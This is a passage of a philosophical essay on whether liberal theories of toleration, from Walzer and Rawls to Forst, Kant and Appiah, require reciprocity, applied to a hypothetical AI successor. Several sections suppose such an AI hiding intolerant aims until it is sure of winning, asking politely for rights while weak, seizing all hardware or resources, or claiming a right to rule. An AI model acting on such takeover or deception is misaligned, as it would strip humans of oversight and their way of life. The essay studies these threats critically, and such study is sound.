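The political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Five Regimes of Toleration*, studies arrangements under which different peoples have lived side by side, many of which tolerated intolerant groups. Multinational empires, from Persia and Rome onwards, mostly left their subject communities alone as long as they kept the peace and paid their taxes. Walzer calls this toleration, "whether or not the members of the different communities are tolerant of one another". The Ottomans let the Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox and Jewish communities govern themselves,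 and members had no right of conscience against their own community.

These empires are poor evidence about liberal tolerance, since Walzer says that imperial rule has never been liberal or democratic. They are also poor evidence about what rulers thought they owed people. Bernard Williams warns in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?* that practices of toleration may reflect only scepticism or indifference. A governor who ignores a sect because it pays its taxes need not believe that he owes it anything. But the empires do refute the broader claim that people have only ever tolerated those who tolerate them in return.

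Relations between states come closer to a liberal example. Liberal governments recognise the sovereignty of countries whose dominant culture or religion condones slavery, torture or the oppression of women, and Walzer counts the bargains their diplomats strike as acts of toleration. But any state may, though none has to, use force to stop practices that "shock the conscience of humankind". Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, for example, stopped the Khmer Rouge. Walzer acknowledges that some of this tolerance is weakness, because intervention is dangerous and expensive. But he also finds it principled, since some statesmen believe that cultural and religious reform has to come from within.

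Walzer (2001) applies a similar rule to closed religious and ethnic groups inside a democracy. According to the article's abstract, political theory has no principled answer to the problem these groups pose. Walzer's pragmatic answer is that a democracy should tolerate them, and even help them reproduce themselves, as long as they do not threaten the democratic order, and should fight them when they do. This is close to Rawls's test of danger, but more generous in one way, because it offers help to groups that may never come to believe in toleration.

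In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of self-governing associations, and he denies that the state has the authority to impose its moral standards on them. A religious community may enforce a strict orthodoxy and expel dissenters, provided that its members are free to leave. Critics reply that this freedom is of little use to a woman who has no money, no schooling and no friends outside the community. Kukathas does expect the associations to tolerate one another, so one that invaded its neighbour could not claim a right to be left alone.

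Even Kukathas, then, keeps reciprocity of conduct between groups while dropping it within them. The usual statement of the condition does not specify whom a party must leave alone. An AI successor might leave every existing human society alone while creating billions of new minds and allowing them no dissent. Kukathas would at least require that those minds be able to leave, but they would have nowhere to go if the successor owned all the hardware they could run on.

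In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, Catriona McKinnon (2013) argues that a liberal state of the kind Rawls describes should tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability. A threat to stability can be much less serious than a threat to survival, so her view does not commit a state to tolerating its own destruction.

### How early the state may act

American and German law differ sharply on how long a state should wait before restricting an intolerant movement, a question Rawls's test leaves open.

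In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the United States Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader. At a rally he had invited a television crew to film, hooded men, some armed, burned a cross, and Brandenburg said in a speech that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government continued to suppress the white race. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The ruling protected Brandenburg's speech even though he plainly rejected the principle that others are owed tolerance.

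Rawls later endorsed this standard but wanted to protect speech further. According to Medina, he held in *Political Liberalism* that a state may restrict political speech, including calls for subversion, only in a constitutional crisis in which free institutions can no longer work effectively or protect themselves. Medina objects that this leaves militants free to prepare the crisis. A preacher who praises martyrdom may never incite an imminent crime, yet over the years he may persuade enough people to endanger the constitution, and by the time the crisis arrives it may be too late to do much about him.

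Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who fled to the United States after Hitler came to power, drew on the fall of Weimar to argue in two 1937 articles that fascism was above all a technique for winning power. He thought it succeeded because democracies extended their freedoms to people who meant to abolish them. He called for "militant democracy", which would ban subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms before fascists could use them to take power.

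The West German constitution of 1949 adopted part of this programme. It allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that, by its aims or its supporters' behaviour, seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. The court banned the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

In the Communist case, the court held that a party does not become unconstitutional merely by rejecting the principles of the democratic order. It must also take an actively combative, aggressive stance towards that order. The law therefore stops short of requiring reciprocity of principle, although it looks as if it does. German law differs most from American law in how early it lets the state act. The court did not require the Communists to have any realistic prospect of success, let alone to be about to use force.

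Germany's Federal Constitutional Court moved closer to Rawls in 2017, when it found that the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) aimed to abolish the democratic order but refused to ban it because nothing suggested that it could succeed. In 2024 the court excluded the party, by then called Die Heimat, from public funding for six years. The party could still campaign with its own money, so the state continued to tolerate it, since tolerating a party does not require funding it.

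The NPD's case also shows the difference between the two forms of reciprocity. The party failed reciprocity of principle, but the court declined to ban it because it was too weak to act on its aims. Medina warns about movements that are weak now but may become stronger. How much weight to give that warning depends on how quickly a movement can grow and whether the courts would notice in time.

### What each form would require of an AI successor

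Step 1 is defensible if it means that nobody has a claim to be left alone while attacking or about to attack others. Locke, Bayle, Mill, Rawls and Kukathas all support that version, as do American and German law. Locke also explicitly supports the stronger version, but Mill and Rawls do not, and even Locke defended it by predicting how people would behave.

Reciprocity of conduct would not require an AI successor to admire human beings, share their values or believe in anybody's rights. The music-composing AI of the previous section would meet this standard as long as it left room for everyone else, but a system that took everything within reach would not, even if it never attacked anyone. Locke's complaint about sects that claim "the possession of all things" fits this case well, because a party that owns everything can end other people's way of life without persecuting them.

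An AI system might behave well only until it was sure of winning, so reciprocity of conduct has to include what the system would do once nobody could stop it. Medina describes militants who accept a truce only until they are sure they can win, and Locke suspected some religious sects of accepting toleration only until they were strong enough to deny it to others.

Reciprocity of principle is too strict a test of who deserves tolerance, because it would exclude the music-composing AI and many harmless human bigots. It could still be valuable as evidence, since a successor that really accepted the principle of tolerance would have a reason to leave others alone even when no outside pressure remained. But sincere and false professions of the principle might look the same from outside, and Locke's requirement that sects teach toleration had the same weakness.

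Liberals could largely do without reciprocity of principle among human beings because institutions kept people's conduct in check. Rawls's citizens can ignore the sect's beliefs when the constitution is secure. Walzer says that in countries such as Belgium and Lebanon, where communities share power, mutual toleration depends less on trust in each other's good will than on trust in the institutions that guard against ill will. When Lebanon's institutions broke down, so did toleration. "I can't live tolerantly alongside a dangerous other", he writes. An AI successor with complete control could remove every such institution, so what it believed or wanted would matter far more than the beliefs of a fringe party.

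Rawls's exception for a sect that is too strong or grows too fast closely fits this situation. His hope that the sect would come to accept tolerance would be doubtful here even with plenty of time, because it relies on the human tendency to become loyal to institutions that treat us well, which an AI system might not share. But under his standard of evidence, a plausible theory about how such minds behave would not justify restricting an AI system that already exists and has a claim to liberty, any more than Rousseau's theory justified restricting believers in damnation.

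That protection covers equal liberty, and control over the long-term future is more than an equal share. Rawls says that no religious principle entitles anyone to demand "a greater liberty for himself" in law or politics. The same would apply to an AI system that claimed the right to rule because it was wiser or the next step in evolution. Refusing to put it in charge would deny it no liberty that anyone else has. People could refuse without proving that it was intolerant, and even a tolerant system could not accuse them of intolerance.

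## Whether refusing to tolerate the intolerant is inconsistent

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who defends tolerance makes an exception to her principle when she wants the police to stop a mob from wrecking a mosque. Popper and Rawls both treated such exceptions as a compromise that a tolerant society has to make, according to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, revised from a 2025 talk. *Tolerance: A Hierarchical Analysis*, a 2019 paper by Godfrey-Smith and Ben Kerr, argues that she is compromising nothing, because the worshippers and the mob are doing different kinds of thing. This answers the simplest charge of inconsistency, but people who think we owe tolerance to everyone as equals face a harder one, since they have to explain how they can then refuse it to anyone.

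### Tolerance at several levels

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr define tolerance as non-interference and intolerance as interference. By interference they mean attempted coercion or constraint, such as injuring or threatening someone or using the law against him. Politely telling him he is wrong does not count. Hostile speech and economic pressure fall in between.

Their account starts from what they call base-level choices, which interfere with nobody. Whether a family rests on Saturday or Sunday is a base-level choice, because either option leaves everybody else free. How to deal with a noisy neighbour is not, because one of the options is to threaten him.

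First-order tolerance means leaving other people's base-level choices alone. A mob that smashes the windows of families who rest on Saturday is first-order intolerant. Second-order tolerance, or meta-tolerance, concerns how one treats other people's tolerance or intolerance. A sheriff who arrests the mob is second-order intolerant, and one who looks away is second-order tolerant. A governor deciding whether to dismiss the sheriff for looking away faces a third-order choice. The levels continue without limit, but Godfrey-Smith thinks those above the third have little practical importance.

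Liberal societies commonly combine first-order tolerance with second-order intolerance. A popular version of the argument, The Conversation's *After Charlottesville, how we define tolerance becomes a key question*, gives the example of New South Wales, where sex between men was illegal until 1984. Legalising it was an act of first-order tolerance. The anti-discrimination laws many countries now have are second-order intolerance, because they penalise people for their intolerance of homosexuality. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr deny that this combination is a compromise, arguing that it makes sense for people who value the freedom to make certain choices to stop others from taking it away.

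Laws sometimes go further than this reasoning supports. Godfrey-Smith says that a baker who refuses to make a cake for a gay wedding is not interfering with anyone, in his sense of the word, and that vilification often isn't interference either. A law against either needs a justification other than stopping interference.

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr also say in The Conversation that the aim is not "tit-for-tat". The sheriff may stop the mob from smashing windows but should not retaliate by forbidding its members to rest on Sunday. In this respect the hierarchical account is closer to Mill's harm principle than to step 1 of the argument about AI successors.

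A person can also be tolerant at both levels. In 2015 more than 3,000 people signed a petition asking Cardiff University to cancel a lecture by the feminist writer Germaine Greer because of her views on trans people. She gave the lecture, and later said that nobody has "a God-given right to speak" and that her opponents should "shout away". Godfrey-Smith is not sure what she meant, but on one reading she would let people speak and also let others try to stop them. This attitude is consistent, though it would do little to protect speakers who are more easily intimidated than Greer. The Ottoman rulers described in the previous section also practised second-order tolerance when they let religious communities discipline their own dissenters.

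### Counting the policies

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr assume that a person may interfere with any of the options at the level below, but not with all of them, because otherwise there might be nothing that other people could do in peace. A set of *n* options therefore allows 2ⁿ − 1 policies, one for each subset of options to interfere with, except the full set.

The town has two base-level choices and so 2² − 1 = 3 first-order policies. Tolerators interfere with nobody, Saturday-haters interfere with families who rest on Saturday, and Sunday-haters interfere with families who rest on Sunday. These three policies allow 2³ − 1 = 7 second-order policies, which allow 2⁷ − 1 = 127 third-order policies. There would be about 1.7 × 10³⁸ fourth-order policies.

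Godfrey-Smith and Kerr call some combinations of policies "behaviorally contradictory", meaning that a person interferes at a higher level with a policy he follows at a lower one. Their example is a homophobe who is intolerant of homophobes. Three of the seven second-order policies in the town would contradict a tolerator's own conduct.

| Whom the second-order policy interferes with | Can a tolerator follow it without contradiction? |
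|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes |
| Saturday-haters | Yes |
| Sunday-haters | Yes |
| Saturday-haters and Sunday-haters | Yes; this is the common liberal pairing |
| Tolerators | No |
| Tolerators and Saturday-haters | No |
| Tolerators and Sunday-haters | No |

Pairing each first-order policy with each second-order policy gives 21 combinations, of which 9 are contradictory and 12 are coherent. The tolerator and the two kinds of hater each have four coherent combinations available. A Saturday-hater who smashes windows and also attacks tolerators and Sunday-haters is consistent in the same way as the liberal, since each permits only the policy he follows.

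Coherence alone is therefore no argument for tolerance. Godfrey-Smith likewise describes the scheme as neutral between more toleration and less, though it does identify some especially problematic combinations. An AI successor could be fully coherent even if it ended every other way of life and attacked anyone who tried to protect one.

### Why the higher levels become intolerant

Godfrey-Smith and Kerr also considered the assumption that the sole purpose of higher-level policies is to secure goods at lower levels, such as the freedom to choose a day of rest. They call this assumption teleological and found that it quickly makes defensible policies very intolerant at the higher levels.

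In the town, for example, a sheriff who cares only about protecting both days of rest should permit one of the three first-order policies and interfere with the other two. On a strict version of the assumption, the governor should permit only sheriffs who do exactly this, which is one of the seven second-order policies. Whoever supervises the governor should permit only one of the 127 third-order policies.

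The governor would then dismiss a pacifist sheriff who has never smashed a window but will not use force against people who do. That seems reasonable, since stopping such people is a sheriff's job. But by the same reasoning, the governor would also interfere with private citizens who share the pacifist's attitude, which would be oppressive. People who would welcome an intolerant AI successor but do nothing to bring one about are in much the same position, since they coerce nobody but are willing to tolerate something that would.

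A liberal can avoid this result by dropping the teleological assumption and valuing people's free choices at every level. But Godfrey-Smith and Kerr pointed out in 2019 that the original difficulty then returns. If we should be tolerant because free choices deserve respect, it seems we should also tolerate the mob's free choice to smash windows. The liberal pairing would then be a compromise after all, "a falling away from an ideal of wholesale tolerance".

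Godfrey-Smith avoids this difficulty, at least for speech, by defending free speech on the narrower ground that people should be able to make up their own minds about what to believe. This gives him a reason to protect a controversial lecture, but no comparable reason to protect protesters who make the lecture impossible, because they are not only trying to change people's beliefs. Other defences of tolerance need a similar restriction. Someone who respects all choices equally cannot consistently stop the mob, but they could if they respected only people's choices about their own lives. Unconditional cosmopolitanism, the subject of the next section, lacks this restriction because it requires respect even for the aim of ending all other minds.

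### Paperclips and other people's iron

Making paperclips is a stock example of an AI goal that humans would find pointless. An AI that makes them from its own wire is making a base-level choice. Humans may think this wastes a great mind, but if they seize the wire, they are the intolerant ones. If the AI takes everyone else's iron to make more paperclips, it is interfering with them, and stopping it is the same kind of second-order intolerance that liberal societies already practise. Joe Carlsmith's law-abiding paperclip lovers, discussed in a later section, resemble the AI that uses its own wire.

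The second AI might not object to human beings. An AI could dismantle a bridge for its iron without objecting to bridges or to the people who use them. Forst's analysis of tolerance begins with an objection, but such an AI would still be intolerant under Godfrey-Smith and Kerr's definition, because it interferes. Their definition is more useful for judging successors, since people would lose their way of life whether or not the AI disliked it.

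The example assumes that everyone agrees who owns which iron. Suppose instead that the AI steals nothing, but reaches every unclaimed asteroid first and turns it into paperclips. It has coerced nobody, so it doesn't seem to have interfered with anyone in Godfrey-Smith's sense. Yet it may have prevented many other ways of life from arising, which counts as a kind of intolerance under step 3 of the argument.

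It seems more natural to treat fair shares as a separate requirement from tolerance than to stretch the word "interference" to include taking too much of what nobody owns. We would call a settler who fenced off an entire empty continent greedy before we called him intolerant. If the two requirements are separate, someone who objects to the asteroid-eating AI needs a principle about dividing resources as well as one about tolerance.

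### Equal standing and those who deny it

The hierarchical account does not explain why anyone should value first-order tolerance. In *The difficulty of tolerance*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases tolerance on the equal standing of fellow citizens. He is interested in what he calls pure tolerance, where people go on disagreeing but respect one another fully. He distinguishes this from a racist's self-restraint, which is only second best because it would be better if he stopped being a racist. Scanlon thinks all members of a society are equally entitled to help determine what it will become, partly by voting and partly through an "informal politics" in which people change customs by persuasion and example.

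Giving others an equal part in shaping society is riskier than it sounds. Scanlon does not mind if other people swim naked, but he would dislike living in a society where nude bathing was so normal that his swimsuit drew stares. He has no religion, and he would be very unhappy if almost everyone around him became deeply religious, even if the law still protected his right to have none. He considers such fears legitimate, but he thinks people who deny others an equal part in shaping their society are alienated from their fellow citizens at the deepest level. They must also be prepared to deny it to their own children, who may grow up to disagree with them.

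Scanlon then asks how much of this equal standing the intolerant keep. He thinks it is not intolerant to stop persecutors, because their victims' rights require it. He also thinks a state may teach tolerance in its schools, or even print "In Tolerance We Trust" on its coins, because this gives each group as much standing as it can claim while granting the same to others. He finds free speech for the intolerant more difficult. A group might say that people like him must leave the country or be eliminated. Asking him to regard this as one more point of view, with as good a claim to a hearing as any other, "seems to be to demand too much", he writes.

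Scanlon separates people from their opinions. In his view, the opinion that others should be eliminated has no right to be represented, but the people who hold it are still entitled to be heard because they are fellow citizens. Others can respect their right to speak without regarding what they say as a reasonable option.

This argument depends on a relationship between people who already share a society. Most are born into it, and they have to obey its laws as long as they stay. Scanlon does not think a church has to admit people who reject its beliefs, because it would lose its point if it had to include everyone. An AI that nobody has built is not a fellow citizen, though one that already lived under a country's laws might have a claim to equal standing. Equal standing, like the equal liberty that Rawls defends, would not entitle it to take charge.

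### The charge that equal respect defeats itself

In *Can Tolerance Be Grounded in Equal Respect?* (2012), the political theorist Enzo Rossi argues that tolerance based on equal respect is self-defeating, because it cannot set limits without treating people unequally. He uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which is esteem for something about a person, such as her paintings, and recognition respect, which we owe people simply as people. Tolerance based on equal respect relies on recognition respect. Rossi argues that if we owe this to all citizens as citizens, nothing in the idea of respect allows us to withhold it from the intolerant. Anyone who excludes them must appeal to some other value, which is then the real basis of tolerance.

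Rossi first attacks the idea that a state may promote tolerance because it offers each group the standing that the group would grant to others. He imagines an intolerant group that is happy for others to be intolerant towards it, perhaps because it is dominant and has little to fear. He argues that a state that spent this group's taxes on promoting tolerance would be discriminating against the group, and that reciprocity could not justify this. Rossi favours promoting tolerance, but he denies that reciprocity is enough to defend it.

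His example matters more for a powerful AI than for any human group. A system that was certain to win could sincerely accept a rule that anyone may destroy anyone else if they can. Larry Page's reported remark about competing intelligences comes close to such a rule. The reciprocity condition therefore has to require reciprocal conduct, because a strong party could meet a condition that only required willingness to live by the same rule as everyone else.

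Rossi then argues that the demand Scanlon found excessive is only a demand for equal treatment, and that if a theory of equal respect cannot meet it, the theory is at fault. He concludes that Scanlon really values a certain kind of society and would tolerate only people committed to tolerance, because they fit into it. This is unfair to Scanlon, who ends up affirming the right of the intolerant to be heard. Rossi also tends to treat respect for people as if it required equal treatment of their conceptions of the good, whereas Scanlon explicitly separates the two.

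Rossi's other main target is Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, who thinks that tolerance should go beyond non-interference to the public recognition of groups that society has marginalised. Rossi points out that neo-Nazis and Roma are both unpopular and marginalised. Most people would recognise the Roma and not the neo-Nazis, but he doubts that equal respect alone can justify the distinction. Galeotti later argued that anyone who claims recognition from others acknowledges their authority to respond, and so implicitly accepts equal respect. Rossi finds this too optimistic, because groups often claim recognition as a tactic, and some want esteem only for themselves. We would have the same reason to doubt an AI that asked politely for its rights while it was still too weak to take them.

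### Two replies to the charge

Forst's account of toleration contains an answer to Rossi. He contrasts two conceptions of toleration that have developed historically. On the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its faith on the authority's terms, as the French crown did for Protestants in the Edict of Nantes (1598). On the respect conception, citizens tolerate one another under norms they can all share as free and equal persons. Limits on tolerance must be justifiable reciprocally and generally. People may not claim for themselves what they deny to others, or base a common rule on religious or ethical beliefs that others have no reason to share.

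This test distinguishes between Rossi's two groups without ranking them. Neo-Nazis who want to drive out the Roma cannot justify this to the Roma on terms both could share as equals. A rule that nobody may drive anybody out passes the test and protects neo-Nazis as well as Roma. It will frustrate the neo-Nazis more, just as a ban on burglary frustrates burglars more, but it applies to everyone and does not imply that anyone counts for less. The test also rules out the bargain Rossi's dominant group would accept, because a rule of mutual intolerance has to be justifiable to its victims as well as to the likely winners.

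Rossi could reply that Forst assumes people are free and equal, which the intolerant deny. Forst does assume this, but the assumption is the equal respect that the theory started from, and Rossi's charge was that the theory could set limits only by bringing in some other value. Someone who denies that people are equals will not find the theory persuasive, but that does not make it inconsistent.

Rossi discusses a second reply, which he finds in Arthur Ripstein's interpretation of Kant. Critics have long objected that a principle of equal freedom cannot resolve conflicts between one person's freedom and another's. Ripstein answers that equal freedom means people are independent of one another, not that they have equal amounts of some benefit. Each person may use her own powers to pursue her own purposes, but she may not force others to serve them.

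An account of tolerance based on independence would allow people to restrict intolerance solely because it violates someone's independence. A baker who loses half his customers to a new bakery is as independent as before. But if his rival locks him in the cellar, he loses his independence, and the police can free him without deciding whose bread is better or whose life is more worthwhile.

Rossi calls Ripstein's argument "quite a forceful reply" and concedes that it makes the limits of tolerance consistent with equal treatment, "at least procedurally". He responds with an argument from Bernard Williams. Liberals distinguish between a state that aims to destroy a way of life and one whose neutral rules have that effect, but a nonliberal believer whose faith is dying out takes little comfort in knowing that nobody intended it. Rossi concludes that Ripstein's argument will persuade only people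 who are already liberals, and that everyone else will still experience the restrictions as unequal treatment.

This is a reasonable criticism of liberals who hope to win everybody's agreement, but it is not the one Rossi began with. Having conceded that the Kantian limits are consistent, he can no longer say that tolerance based on equal respect must defeat itself. Liberals also don't need to convert everyone. Kelly and McPherson (2001), in *On tolerating the unreasonable*, argue that justice requires us to tolerate people who are morally or philosophically unreasonable, as long as they are politically reasonable. Williams's believer could keep rejecting the philosophy behind liberal institutions and still have a full claim to tolerance.

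Ripstein's reply has a weakness when applied to AI successors. A successor that outcompeted everyone and gradually bought up all the iron might never force anyone to serve its purposes. People would still be independent, like the baker who loses his customers, but they might have almost no resources left to pursue their own purposes.

### Setting the limits by results

Rossi prefers to set the limits of tolerance by asking which arrangement best promotes what we value. This might be moral ideals, such as well-being or human excellence, or practical goals, such as peace and stability. Both approaches are instrumental, because they treat tolerance as a means to something else. Both can consistently exclude the intolerant, because neither requires treating all conceptions of the good equally.

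But judging successors by their results might favour an intolerant one. If the aim is the greatest total well-being, a successor that wiped out everyone else might be acceptable as long as its own minds were numerous and happy enough. If the aim is stability, a successor with no surviving rivals might do extremely well. Someone who wants to exclude such successors on instrumental grounds also has to value the survival of many different ways of life. Critics who do not share that value can then complain of being excluded, as the intolerant did.

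Instrumental limits also bring back the problem of the pacifist sheriff. If tolerance is only a tool for protecting certain goods, there is always a reason to interfere with people who fail to protect them, and with people who tolerate that failure. In practice, the drawbacks of so much interference would usually be a reason to stop well short of this. But the pacifist would then be free only because of those drawbacks, whereas an account based on respect would give him a claim to his freedom.

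A theory of equal respect still needs predictions about results. It permits people to stop an attack because the attack violates someone's independence. Rossi describes the theory's defenders as restraining people who are merely "inclined to interfere", but an inclination violates nobody's independence unless someone acts on it. Anyone who wants to act before an attack therefore has to predict one, and Rawls's standard of evidence for restricting a sect would apply to that prediction.

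## Whether cosmopolitanism can be unconditional

Suppose two civilisations live on neighbouring planets. The Potters want to make pots. The Sweepers want the Potters gone, and no gift or treaty would make them want it less. A passing cosmopolitan captain has a ship that could stop a Sweeper attack. If she is an ordinary cosmopolitan, she cares about the people on both planets, so she stops the attack and does the Sweepers as little harm as she can. An unconditional cosmopolitan faces a harder problem, because she owes the same respect to every mind's aims and these two aims cannot both succeed.

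Few cosmopolitans have held the unconditional view. Most of the well-known ones would let the captain act, and they limit openness roughly where Mill and Rawls limit tolerance, at what people do to one another.

### Kant's peaceable visitor

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant gives people one right as citizens of the world, the right to hospitality, which he does not regard as a matter of kindness. Locals may not treat a foreigner as an enemy for arriving, as long as he behaves peaceably, but they may send him away unless that would be fatal to him. He can visit and offer to deal with them, but he needs a special agreement to stay as their guest. Kant derives the right from the shape of the earth. Nobody originally had a better claim than anyone else to any part of it, and since people cannot spread out for ever over a sphere, they must eventually put up with one another.

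The proviso about peaceable behaviour is a form of reciprocity of conduct, and Kant holds hosts to the same standard as visitors. He condemns coastal peoples who robbed passing ships and enslaved stranded travellers. He is much angrier with the trading powers of Europe, who "counted the inhabitants as nothing" and brought soldiers into India under the pretence of setting up trading posts. Kant thinks China and Japan, which had experience of such guests, were wise to restrict them. China let them come only as far as the border, and Japan admitted only the Dutch, whom it treated like prisoners. In approving of this, Kant lets hosts act on the record of earlier visitors before new arrivals have done anything wrong, which is defensible because closing a port is a mild measure.

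According to Meckstroth's *Hospitality, or Kant's Critique of Cosmopolitanism and Human Rights*, scholars disagree about what the right of hospitality involves. He reads it as Kant's contribution to a centuries-old argument among just war theorists about who counts as an enemy. On this reading, arriving with an offer of trade is not enough to make someone an enemy. *Kant's Condition of Hospitality* describes the right as mainly preventive. The right civilises first contact in peacetime and imposes duties on both guest and host.

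Kant's right to visit would cover a Sweeper tourist who privately wishes the Potters gone, but not a Sweeper fleet. The Potters would not have to wait for the fleet before acting. Kant also holds that peoples who live side by side without a common law wrong each other by that fact alone, and that each should, for its own security, urge its neighbours to join it in a league. The Potters could therefore ask the Sweepers for guarantees and decide for themselves what a refusal meant.

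Kant's rule that a stranger may not be turned away if this would kill him could protect an AI system that already existed and had nowhere else to run. If turning it away would destroy it, its hosts would have to keep it running for as long as it was peaceable, though they would not have to give it control. Kant's argument that people must tolerate each other because they share a finite globe is harder to extend. Civilisations with whole galaxies to expand into could avoid each other, and might never need to tolerate anyone. That would change if a successor took everything within reach, because the universe would soon be as crowded as the earth.

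### Appiah's counter-cosmopolitans

In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah finds two strands in the cosmopolitan ideal. The first is universal concern, which means having obligations to people far beyond one's own kin and country. The second is respect for legitimate difference, which means taking an interest in the practices and beliefs that give particular lives their significance. A cosmopolitan neither expects nor wants everyone to converge on a single way of life. Appiah warns that these two ideals will sometimes clash, and says that cosmopolitanism is in a sense "the name not of the solution but of the challenge".

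In the case of the Sweepers, universal concern favours protecting the Potters, while respect for difference seems to favour letting the Sweepers live in their own way. Appiah can avoid this conflict only because he asks for respect for *legitimate* difference, so his position depends heavily on what "legitimate" excludes.

Appiah says most about this question when he describes people who share only half of the cosmopolitan ideal. They offer a place to every human being, on condition that everyone ends up the same. In *The Case for Contamination*, a magazine article adapted from his book, he calls them counter-cosmopolitans. His main example is a worldwide movement of young Muslim fundamentalists who reject nationalism and the claims of kin to build a community open to anyone who will share their faith. He stresses that the vast majority of them will never attack anybody. He puts Mao and Pol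 Pot, who wanted to eradicate religion, in the same class.

Counter-cosmopolitans are universalists without tolerance, but Appiah adds that tolerance alone does not distinguish them from cosmopolitans, since both groups tolerate some things and not others. The Muslim fundamentalists he describes are happy for people to eat kebabs or meatballs as long as the meat is halal, and cosmopolitans will not tolerate genocide. Unlike counter-cosmopolitans, cosmopolitans believe that there are many values worth living by, that nobody can live by all of them, and that their own knowledge is provisional. Appiah calls these beliefs pluralism and fallibilism. Counter-cosmopolitans allow variety only "in matters that don't matter". An AI successor could easily be tolerant in this way. It might permit thousands of styles of music among minds that all had to pursue the same goal, and would seem very open-minded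 to an observer who looked only at the music.

Appiah does not require people to become pluralists, because he thinks nobody can respect human diversity and also expect everyone to be cosmopolitan. In his view, the Amish, who keep the rest of the world away, owe other people only the basic obligations that everyone has. He went further in *Making Sense of Cosmopolitanism*, an interview with Yates (2009), saying that even a person who hopes the whole world will one day live in the same way can be a cosmopolitan, provided that everyone comes to see it as the best way to live. He ruled out "wanting to settle things by coercion in the short run". By this standard, it would be acceptable, if unwelcome, for a Sweeper to try to persuade the Potters to stop having children, but not to poison their wells.

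Appiah's response to wrongdoing also depends on how serious it is. When Yates asked about Saudi Arabia's ban on women driving, then still in force, Appiah said he would criticise it and support organisations that worked for women's rights there. Faced with genocide, he would stop talking and try to end it if he had the resources, and otherwise impose whatever penalties he could. So a captain whose ship was too weak to block the fleet should at least refuse to sell it fuel.

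He denies that a liberal who is intolerant of radical intolerance contradicts herself. One can care about individual freedom, he says, and still understand that it takes different forms in different places. He treats this old problem briefly, but he concedes that freedom does not appeal to everybody and that politics has losers. He scorns statements that try to avoid having any losers. A UNESCO convention on cultural diversity affirms "equal dignity of and respect for all cultures", and he asks whether that includes the Ku Klux Klan and the Taliban. But even the convention is not unconditional, since it also bars anyone from invoking it to infringe human rights.

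A review published by the Carnegie Council objects that Appiah supplies no principle for deciding which differences to accommodate. The reviewer grants that Appiah would never treat fascism as one more custom to get used to, but thinks philosophy should help explain why. Mulligan (2015), in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance*, offers a principle that would help. He argues that there are many moral goods, that nobody can rank them, and that states must therefore leave people room to pursue different ones. A person may choose a life of strict obedience or of radical protest, and neither choice is morally better. Liberty is the rule under which people pursue all these goods, rather than another good competing with them. Mulligan takes from Eric Mack the idea that everyone is free to pursue them "subject only to their according a like freedom to others".

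This principle lets the captain stop the Sweepers without deciding that pots are better than empty planets. She objects that their project leaves no room for anyone else to have one. A Sweeper who thinks only one thing is good will reject the pluralism behind the principle, but the captain does not need his agreement.

Appiah's hopes for living with difference rest more on habit than on principle. Foot-binding lasted for a thousand years in China and largely disappeared within a generation, though people must already have known that it was harmful. He wants people from different societies to talk because they will get used to one another, whether or not they agree. This hope is sensible for creatures that get used to things, but less so for a mind with a fixed aim.

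### Decent peoples and outlaw states

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls gives the fullest account of how much difference a liberal country should accept abroad. He was not strictly a cosmopolitan, because his concern there is justice between whole peoples, which he distinguishes from the cosmopolitan's concern with the well-being of each individual. Many cosmopolitans have complained that he accepts too much difference.

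Rawls imagines a country called Kazanistan, where Islam is the favoured religion and only Muslims can hold the highest offices. People of other faiths can practise freely, and the government consults every group before it makes important decisions. Kazanistan has no aggressive aims and respects basic human rights. Rawls calls such a people decent and thinks liberal peoples should tolerate it, which for him means more than leaving it alone. They should recognise it as an equal member, in good standing, of the society of peoples. In return, Kazanistan must accept the rules that govern relations between peoples, though it need not become liberal. So Rawls asks for something close to reciprocity of principle in dealings between countries.

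Outlaw states refuse to comply with those rules and consider their own interests a sufficient reason for war. Liberal and decent peoples have a right not to tolerate them. The Sweepers would be an outlaw state even if they had a perfect democracy at home and voted on the attack.

Rawls's standard also covers how a society treats its own members, even if it is peaceful abroad. In a footnote he considers a society like that of the Aztecs, which is harmless to its neighbours but keeps a slave class and sacrifices some of its members. He thinks outsiders could justifiably intervene if the abuses were egregious and sanctions had failed. A successor that left humans alone but tormented the minds it created would fail Rawls's standard for the same reason.

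Mulligan is stricter than Rawls about what happens inside a country, because he thinks liberal states should not tolerate states that deny their citizens room to live in different ways. Kazanistan's rule about high office would presumably trouble him. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because intolerance in Mulligan's sense can be very mild. He compares it to the stern words and obedience training people use on a dog that jumps up at visitors.

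The reciprocity condition therefore appears in cosmopolitan thought, usually as reciprocity of conduct, but neither Kant nor Appiah makes concern for people depend on it. A captured Sweeper pilot would still have a claim to food and medical care, because concern for her welfare does not depend on what she was trying to do.

### Derrida's open house

The French philosopher Jacques Derrida is the best-known dissenter. A passage from his book *Of Hospitality*, reproduced in *An insoluble antinomy* (2020), describes a law of unlimited hospitality, under which the host gives the new arrival his whole home and himself, "without asking a name, or compensation, or the fulfilment of even the smallest condition". Kant's right of hospitality does not meet this standard, because it requires the visitor to be peaceable and lets the host turn him away.

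Unconditional hospitality is an extreme ideal, but it is attractive because conditions tend to select guests who resemble the host. *Hospitality in and beyond Religions* explains that, for Derrida, a welcome given purely by the rules of etiquette leaves no room for surprise, and that hosts who protect themselves against being unprepared have already shut out the guest as such. This argument has some force when applied to alien minds, because a cosmopolitan is supposed to expect that strange beings may have valuable lives she does not yet understand. If she admits only those whose value she can already see, she will never learn whether the others have such lives.

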